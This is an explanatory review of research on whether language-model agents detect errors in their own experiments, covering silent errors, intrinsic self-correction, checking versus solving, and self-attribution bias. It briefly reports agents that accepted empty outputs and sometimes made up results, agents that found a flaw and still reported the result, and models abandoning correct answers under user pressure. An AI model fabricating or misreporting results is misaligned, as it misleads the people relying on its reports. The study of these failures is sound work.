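# Whether language models catch errors in their own experimental work

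## What it means for an agent to check its own experiment

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, writes and runs code, reads the output and reports conclusions with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, uses a broad definition that requires the system to carry out at least one stage of research in which it selects the next action without a human. This covers agents that only propose hypotheses as well as those that go from an idea to a finished manuscript. When an agent runs experiments, the same model often both produces a result and judges whether it is reliable.

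Agents now do enough research that whether they check their own experiments matters in practice. Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026. The term comes from a 0-to-5 scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) defines a 4 ("leads") as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude models also did the measuring, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how the company carries out some 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model then judged how automated they were.

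Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think automation could shift human effort towards verifying that agents designed and ran their experiments correctly. They add that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

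### The research loop

An agent's experimental work follows a loop: plan, code, run, read, report, review. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by a very similar list from Epoch AI (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate), which has no separate review phase.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a new prompting method helps a model answer test questions. When planning the experiment, the agent chooses the questions, the baseline and the way of scoring, and it can check whether the comparison might show a gain even if the prompting method did nothing. It then writes a script that sends each question to the model, extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the key. The agent can test this script on a few hand-made cases with known answers before the full run. During the run, it can watch the logs. Epoch AI lists this monitoring as a separate task, with the aim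 of catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again.

When the agent reads the results, it can compare them with what it expected and open some of the raw outputs. When it writes the report, it can check each sentence against the run record, which is everything the run left behind: code, logs, data files, intermediate results and the agent's own messages. The last step is review, which the agent can do in the same session or pass to a fresh context, a new session that sees the work but not the conversation that produced it.

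Errors enter at all of these points. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for rediscovering scientific insights, sorts agents' errors by stage. An agent may leave out a critical control condition in planning, extract answers incorrectly in the implementation, run only a handful of samples, or misread a statistical pattern in the analysis. Whether the agent catches an error therefore depends partly on where it looks. A bug in answer extraction is visible in the code and the raw outputs, but the report may show only the resulting percentage.

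### Loud errors, silent errors and external feedback

An error is loud if it produces a visible sign, such as a crash or an error message, and silent if the code finishes and returns a number that is wrong or does not mean what its reader thinks it means.

*PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers from start to finish, reports a failure that should have been easy to catch. On a computational electrodynamics task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote scripts that ran without an error but produced zero output. Agents in that position typically accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases they made up results. Other silent errors produce ordinary-looking numbers. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the programs that ran often applied the wrong filter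 to the data or gave the answer in the wrong unit. Of the answers from programs that ran, 64.8% were silently wrong under the worst of four conditions and 20.7% under the best.

An agent's final answer may show no sign of an error, even to a careful reader. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports on four agent products and frameworks, found silent errors to be the largest group of symptoms, with 108 reports. Evidence of such an error may be in a tool log, in the changed files or somewhere in a long history of actions.

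A loud error provides external feedback, which is information about correctness that does not come from the model's own judgement, such as a test result, a measurement or the output of a proof checker. A clean exit is also external feedback, but only on whether the code runs. Ding and colleagues point to systems where external feedback covers more than that. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator executes and scores them. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules. Most experiments have no such external check, and self-critique does not provide one. Ding and colleagues note that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work, though that model is now several generations old.

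An agent can also produce external feedback for itself. If it counts the lines in a file, the count is as reliable as one made by anyone else. But a test it writes is only as good as the expectations it builds into the test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop software features over several stages, whether agents passed their own tests barely predicted whether they passed the hidden ones. Some of the agents' tests targeted the right behaviour but encoded the wrong expected result.

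### The dropped answers

Suppose the agent from the earlier example tests its new prompting method and a baseline on 1,000 questions. The baseline gets 610 right, or 61%, and the new method gets 592 right. The new method also makes the model write very long responses, and 200 of them are cut off before they reach an answer. The scoring script cannot parse those 200, so it drops them and calculates accuracy on the remaining 800, which gives the new method 74%.

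Reported score: 592 / 800 = 74.0%

True score: 592 / 1,000 = 59.2%

The agent reports a gain of 13 points for a method that came out 1.8 points below the baseline. Nothing crashed. A significance test would not help either. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.2 points, so the imaginary gain is almost six standard errors from zero and any routine test will call it real. (The true difference is less than one standard error, so the experiment shows no improvement and does not establish harm.)

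| Check | What the agent gets back | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the scored items | 800, where the plan had 1,000 | Yes |
| Read raw outputs, including unparsed ones | Texts that stop before an answer | Yes |
| Rescore with another script that counts every question | 59.2% | Yes |
| Rerun the script | 74.0% again | No |
| Reread the report | A clear account of a 13-point gain | No |

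Counting takes one line of code and is probably the most useful of the five checks for the effort. It shows that something is off but not by how much. Until someone reads the 200 missing answers, the new method could have anywhere from 592 to 792 right, a score between 59.2% and 79.2%. If the answers had simply been in an odd format, many of them could have been correct. The right fix would then have been a better parser, and the method might have been a real improvement.

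The agent can settle that only by reading the raw outputs, and a small sample is usually enough to show a problem. With a fifth of the texts broken, ten drawn at random from all 1,000 will include at least one broken text about 89% of the time. The sample has to come from all 1,000 because the 800 that the script kept include no broken texts.

Rescoring works as long as the second script does not reuse the rule that drops answers. If the agent copies its old parser and denominator into that script, both will output 74%.

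Rerunning fails because the fault is not random, and the same rule is applied to the same outputs. Fresh outputs from the model would shift the figures slightly, but roughly 200 answers would be lost again. Even starting over may not be enough. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied coding agents built on GPT-5, Llama 4 and other models, and found that the wrong fixes an agent produced in five attempts at the same task were nearly identical. The agent had misread the task in the same way each time. Those models are more than a year old, but the reasoning does not depend on their age, because agreement between runs helps rule out chance but does very little to rule out a mistake that every run repeats.

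The report contains no sign of the 200 answers. If the agent had written "592/800" beside the percentage, an alert reader of the report might have caught the error.

### From suspicion to a changed conclusion

A successful check has four steps: suspecting a fault, locating it, correcting it, and changing the conclusion.

In the example, the agent might suspect an error because of the count of 800, or because a 13-point jump seems too large for a change of prompt. To locate the fault, it has to trace the missing answers to the line that discards them. It could fail here by deciding, for instance, that the script lost some questions to a network failure and that the loss was harmless. To correct the fault, it has to count the broken answers as wrong. Dropping the same 200 questions from the baseline would make the denominators match and the comparison look fair, but the new method's failures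 would still not count against it.

The agent then has to change its conclusion by withdrawing the claimed improvement and anything it built on that claim, such as a follow-up experiment that adopted the new prompt because it had appeared to perform better. None of the earlier steps guarantees this, and agents sometimes find a flaw and report the result anyway.

Agents can complete much of the sequence. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, lists several faults that agents found in the set-up their human operator had given them. One agent discovered that a numerical routine returned invalid gradients at a point contained in the record solution, and it documented the fix. Another noticed that two benchmark files were identical byte for byte, a fault that would not have produced an error message. These were the operator's mistakes, though, and an agent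 that catches them may not be as good at catching its own.

### Hits and false alarms

Describing how good a checker is requires both its hit rate (the share of faulty results it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound results it flags).

If 20 of 100 finished experiments contain a silent error, which is close to the best rate in the Eurostat benchmark, a checker that never flags anything misses all 20. Flagging every experiment gives a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the person receiving the results learns nothing about which experiments are faulty. Such a checker would have rejected the baseline's valid 61% along with the bogus 74%. Flagging experiments by coin toss is no better, because about 10 of the roughly 50 flagged experiments would be faulty, the same one in five as in the full set.

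More generally, let *p* be the share of results that are faulty, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged result really is faulty is then

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *H* equals *F*, this reduces to *p* for any checker that flags at all, so a flag carries no information. A checker with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 16 of the 20 faulty experiments and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. Of the 76 experiments it passed, 4 would be faulty, or about 5%.

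Where faults are rare, most of the same checker's flags would be false. With only 2 faulty experiments in 100, it would flag, on average, 1.6 faulty results and 9.8 sound ones, so about six flags in seven would be wrong. A test of error-finding that contains only faulty work can't measure these false flags. A model can score 100% on it by flagging everything, so a high score doesn't show that the model can distinguish faulty work from sound work.

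For agents working on software, *FeatureArc* gives a rough idea of how they behave both when there is an earlier error to find and when there isn't. Agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, which is roughly a 5% hit rate. Their behaviour also hardly depended on whether there was an error to find. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after failed stages and 15.3% after passed ones. When an agent's own final test failed, the agent usually dismissed the failure without a baseline check, which would have shown whether the same test had already failed before its changes. Some of those dismissals may well have been correct, but the agent hadn't run the check that would have confirmed it.

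## Correcting an answer without outside feedback

The easiest way to check a model's work is to ask the model to look again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no external feedback, not even a hint that something is wrong. An agent may have few other options when nothing external checks its experiment. In 2023, several groups found that a second look often made answers worse. The models they tested are long obsolete, and part of the result no longer holds for newer ones.

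In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer the first time. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters (CommonSenseQA) and 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). They tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions from each of the first two sets and on the same 100 from HotpotQA. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt.

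| Accuracy (%) | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revision stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

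Some of these drops are small enough to be noise (82% to 80% is four questions out of 200), but final accuracy is no higher than initial accuracy in any of the six rows. Llama-2's accuracy fell much further, from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and neither model beat its first score with any of them.

The last column shows why earlier work had looked so promising. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as the two matched, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. This helps a lot on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a program that started with GPT-3.5's first answers and then guessed at random among the untried options would fix half of the errors in two rounds. It would score 87.9%, while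 GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% by revising its own answers.

Other gains came from poor first prompts. A method called Self-Refine had raised scores on a task in which the model writes text using a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues stated the full requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, compared with 61.1% after revision with Self-Refine's prompts. Revision then lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

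Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found both problems across the literature. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give with the information available to it. By that standard, they found no convincing case in work up to May 2024 of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models did correct themselves when given reliable external feedback, and after large-scale training for correction. They also argue that negative results should come from strong correction prompts, because the failure of a weak prompt such as "review your answer" proves little.

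### The arithmetic of a second look

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *h* the share of right answers that revision spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

If a model's initial accuracy is *a* = 0.80, and revision makes right answers wrong at a rate of *h* = 0.06 and corrects wrong answers at a rate of *r* = 0.20, then accuracy falls to 0.792. Out of 100 answers, revision makes 4.8 of the 80 right ones wrong and corrects only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls even though *r* is more than three times *h*, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

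Revision raises accuracy only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoiling rate, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. With the rates above, revision helps a model whose initial accuracy is below about 77% and makes a more accurate model worse.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same relation and gives a real example. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, or 35%. It changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but those 159 new errors outnumbered the corrections, so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

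The early methods used the answer key to stop once an answer was right. This sets *h* to zero, so the formula reduces to *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, which can't be lower than *a*.

Both rates depend on how well the model can tell good answers from bad. Consider a checker with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and suppose the model revises only the answers it flags. If half of the flagged wrong answers come out right, *r* is 0.40. If every flagged right answer comes out wrong, *h* is 0.10. Starting from 80% accuracy, the result is 0.72 + 0.08, which is 80% again. A fairly good checker has gained nothing. (A real model would do a little better, because it would sometimes arrive at the same right answer again.)

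### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model that fails to correct itself may be unable to find its mistake, or may find it but be unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or keeping track of shuffled objects, and labelled the first wrong step in each. The mistakes were easy to spot. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words. Annotators without any expertise labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle, and they agreed almost perfectly.

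GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the mistakes, but it gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) only 52.9% of the time. Having models check every step separately made them worse at recognising flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect this is because each extra judgement adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently each time, would flag 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions.

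To test repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The model replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers but made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Some of the improvement came from having another try, since replacing a random step still corrected 20.4% of the wrong answers. Even with the true location, the gain depends on the starting accuracy. The researchers calculated that a model starting at 50% on this puzzle would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

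They then simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. On most of the puzzles, correction fixed more answers than it broke once the error-finder was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that, and it was checking another model's work. Models often miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors come from someone else, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the self-correction blind spot.

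Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, also measured error detection separately from repair, using harder GSM8K problems and, again, old models. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku 10.1%. The test contained only wrong solutions, though, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been more inclined to call solutions wrong. Bad guesses about an error's location also seem to hinder repair. When Li gave the models their own guesses about where the error was, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%.

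Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. DeepSeek's model, which was 94% accurate, repaired a smaller share of its errors than the weaker models did, and more of its errors came from misreading the problem than from slips in arithmetic. The idea is plausible and worrying for research agents, because a model that has misread a question will probably misread it again. But the evidence is thin, since DeepSeek's model made only 30 errors and repaired 5, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

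### Giving up a right answer

A model can also change its answer without finding anything wrong with it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenged a model's answer. Some challenges appealed to authority, such as a teacher's opinion or the user's own PhD, but none pointed to a specific mistake. Over 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

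Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so in 100 answers it would change roughly nine right ones and three or four wrong ones. The answers that replaced the wrong ones could still be wrong.

Expressing doubt about a model's answer is a different test from Huang and colleagues' review request. A user's doubt seems to hint that the answer is wrong, so a model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user, and the change is weaker evidence about whether the model can find its own errors. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports fairly direct evidence of deference in Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models. Under repeated pressure, Qwen3's written reasoning sometimes still reached the right answer while its final reply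 switched to a wrong one.

Newer models differ widely in how well they keep a correct answer when challenged. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each correct answer was challenged eight times in a row, in ways ranging from "Are you sure?" to a user insisting on a specific wrong option. Eight of the nine kept their answers better than GPT-4o, an older model not trained to reason this way. GPT-5.1 wavered at least once on 33 of the 578 questions it had first answered correctly. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy but wavered on 347 of 664, though it often returned to the correct answer later. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) likewise found that some of four recent models abandoned correct answers when challenged while others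 kept them, and that initial accuracy alone didn't explain the difference.

The instability that Laban and colleagues called universal now depends on the model. The eight-round test challenged only right answers, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether a model that keeps its answers can also tell right ones from wrong ones. The models' confidence wouldn't have helped to separate them, since it was barely related to correctness.

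### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the hope for self-correction rests on the idea that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. This is true of some problems, such as graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a valid colouring can take a very long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the links. Graph colouring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly.

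In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring and other problems whose solutions a program can check. The model proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison setup, a program judged the model's solutions instead.

| Problems solved (%) | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | A program judges, answering only right or wrong | Same prompt, up to 15 tries, a program picks |
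|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Stacking blocks, with disguised names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

GPT-4's own judgement helped only with the ordinary block-stacking problems. In graph colouring, it rejected 93.5% of the wrong colourings, but it also rejected 113 of the 118 valid ones, a false-alarm rate of 95.8%. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, which is worse than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

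Checking a colouring is easy only if the checker goes through the links one by one, as a program does. A language model may give a judgement without doing that, and GPT-4's criticisms cited links that didn't exist. Stechly and colleagues suggest that if a model mostly retrieves something similar to what it saw in training, a problem's formal difficulty has little bearing on how well the model does. Checking would then be no easier for it than solving.

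Newer models seem to carry out such checks much better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas, another problem in NP. One round of revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. This goes against the strong form of Stechly and colleagues' suggestion, at least for current models, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one for a model too when the conditions are explicit.

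The advantage shrinks as the conditions become less explicit. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily one could verify an answer to each sub-task of a broad reasoning test. The sub-tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision (a correlation of 0.65). Kamoi and colleagues describe tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately. For example, it is hard to list politicians born in New York without errors, but one can check each name by answering a simple question about that person's birthplace.

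Many questions have no such shortcut. Checking the answer to a word problem usually means solving it again, and the second solution can contain the same misunderstanding. Experimental conclusions are mostly like this. Some faults, like the dropped answers in the earlier example, are easy to check for, but no short procedure covers the rest because there is no complete list of the ways an experiment can mislead.

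The pattern across tasks suggests that a model's conclusions from its own experiments are harder to correct than logical formulas. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured *h* and *r* for a model revising such a conclusion.

### What newer models have changed

Reasoning models already reconsider before they give a first reply, so a separate revision has less left to correct. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that adding correction steps to these models brought only marginal gains.

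Reasoning models that reconsider an answer mostly confirm it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a candidate answer to competition and school mathematics problems. In over 90% of cases, further reflection left the answer unchanged, and changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, whereas models from 2023 tended to lose accuracy when they reconsidered. The study did not count errors that a model noticed before its first answer, so it probably understates how much these models correct themselves.

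Zhang's study is the broadest recent test, covering 29 open-weight models, including several trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Accuracy losses like those reported in 2023 are therefore still common, but no longer the norm. One reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, corrected 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers and made 4.2% of its right ones wrong, raising its accuracy by 6.5 points.

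The largest gain on GSM8K may overstate the benefit of revision. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but 17.4% is a very poor first score on grade-school arithmetic, and a better first prompt might have raised it as much. Kamoi and colleagues had already made this kind of objection. In the same run, revision also made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

In Stav and colleagues' experiments, revision gave a significant gain on every benchmark when they pooled results from the five models. But such a gain may require little judgement. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after it corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. With the same rates, any model that started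 above 37% would have lost accuracy.

Revising an answer also takes extra computation, which a model could use to generate new answers instead. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine separate GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number of answers. Stav and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their gains don't show that revising is the best use of the extra computation.

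Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict when revising an answer is likely to help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, the classifier for another Qwen model blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifiers also learned from known answers, which an agent working on an open research question doesn't have.

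The study closest to research work is less encouraging. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for a psychological test. Each item needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and couldn't copy a published item. Of the first items, 23% were valid. The models then explained why the failed items were wrong and tried again, which raised the figure to 44%. They had more help than intrinsic self-correction allows, because an automatic grader told them which items had failed. Even so, the new failures usually broke the same rule as the old ones, and the reasoning models improved no more than the others.

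## Judging one's own work and judging someone else's

A model may miss a mistake in its own answer because the mistake is hard to see, or because the answer is its own. Researchers separate these causes by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appears to come from. They have found two effects this way, the self-correction blind spot and self-attribution bias. A third effect, self-preference, concerns choices between different pieces of work.

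| Effect | What the model judges | What researchers vary | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction blind spot | One error | Whether the error is in the user's text or in the model's own output | How often the model corrects it |
| Self-attribution bias | One piece of work, such as a software patch | Whether the conversation presents it as the model's own | How favourably the model rates it |
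| Self-preference | Two or more different outputs, one of them the model's own | Which model does the judging | How often the model picks its own |

Self-preference can be reasonable, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. This reasoning doesn't justify the other two effects, because the work is identical in both conditions.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* measures the blind spot by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer (for example, that 1 + 1 is 3), and the model replies to it. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with the wrong answer. In the 1 + 1 example, a model corrected the user's error but ended its own reply without correcting the same error there.

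The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions with simple errors, 1,313 grade-school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 maths solutions with real errors by language models. The score is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

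If the model never corrects the user's errors, the formula sets the blind spot to zero. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 90.6% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was the user's, and 46.2% when the error was in its own output. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%.

Fourteen open-weight models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model with that score corrects about 36 errors in its own output for every 100 it corrects when the same errors appear in the user's text. This is different from the share of its own errors that a model misses. For example, a model that corrected 10% of the errors in a user's text and 5% of the same errors in its own output would have a blind spot of 50%, but it would miss 95% of its own errors.

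Appending the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would reduce it from 64.5% to about 7%. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but weren't using it. However, the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author, because a user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has just stated an answer can stop. The benchmark can't separate the effects of these two differences, and "Wait" may work partly because it prompts the model to continue.

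The benchmark also inserted errors that the models hadn't made themselves. When the experiment instead used errors that models had made and left uncorrected, moving those errors to the user's text led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. These results are probably more relevant to an agent's real mistakes, so presenting the agent's work as someone else's would probably help it catch only a small share of them.

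Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied a similar effect in agents that had been asked to audit their reasoning. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the agent's reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated it word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. With the most effective of these labels, agents named and rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from pointing to the error.

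However, the agents' final answers hardly changed. With only 30 problems per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The agents often worked out the right value again without mentioning the wrong one. If a research agent did this, the wrong intermediate figure could stay in the run record, where a later step might use it.

In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, the source of a planted false claim did affect whether the model adopted it. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside.

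### Why a model might overlook its own error

One explanation is that ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. *Self-Correction Bench* counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. The typical example in sets for ordinary chat models contained none, while typical examples in two large sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model sets cut its blind spot by 76%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the training changed the behaviour directly. The explanation also fits the finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

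Chen and colleagues similarly propose that training teaches models to respond to what other people and tools tell them, but gives them little practice in disputing claims in their own reasoning. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to reject the planted claim.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account of why generating a token (a word or part of one) could suppress the detection of its error. Let *h*ₜ be the model's internal state after token *t*. The matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over *T* tokens gives an operator *F*, which turns an initial disturbance δ*h*₀ into

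δ*h*_T = *F* δ*h*₀.

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *F*. If ρ is 1.3, a disturbance in the leading direction grows by 30% each time *F* is applied, and if ρ is 0.8, it shrinks by 20%. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. When ρ is that large, an error in the model's own output spreads through its internal state until the wrong continuation looks at least as likely as the right one. An error from outside enters as fixed text, which the model can compare with an undisturbed context.

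The argument doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain, though the idea is intuitive. In both conditions of *Self-Correction Bench*, the errors are fixed text that the model reads but never generates, so the difference the proof relies on is missing.

The account of "Wait" also has a problem. In the theory, a word triggers correction if its effect on the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu call this threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, because it is then zero or negative, but that is the range in which they say the blind spot exists. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" by assuming ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove.

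Their measurements fit the theory. Text models with ρ between 1.08 and 1.42 had blind spots of 61–70%, and those with ρ between 0.74 and 0.91 had blind spots of 8–14%. But the first group was trained on worked examples and the second through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, so any other property that differs between the groups would correlate with blind spots in the same way. For now, the training-data explanation has better support.

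### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

An agent that checks an experiment usually has to judge finished work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to this, comparing three ways of asking a model to rate work. In the fresh-context design, the work appears in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn design, the work is in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn design, the model produces and rates the work in a single reply.

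One experiment used patches for real software issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve. The rating model scored how likely each patch was to be correct, and the project's tests showed whether it was. Khullar and colleagues then calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

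| How the model saw its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

In the fresh context, the ratings put about 1 in 100 random pairs in the wrong order. In the same turn, they did so for about 11 in 100. (The paper's text gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the rating model and a figure caption gives GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced these scores.)

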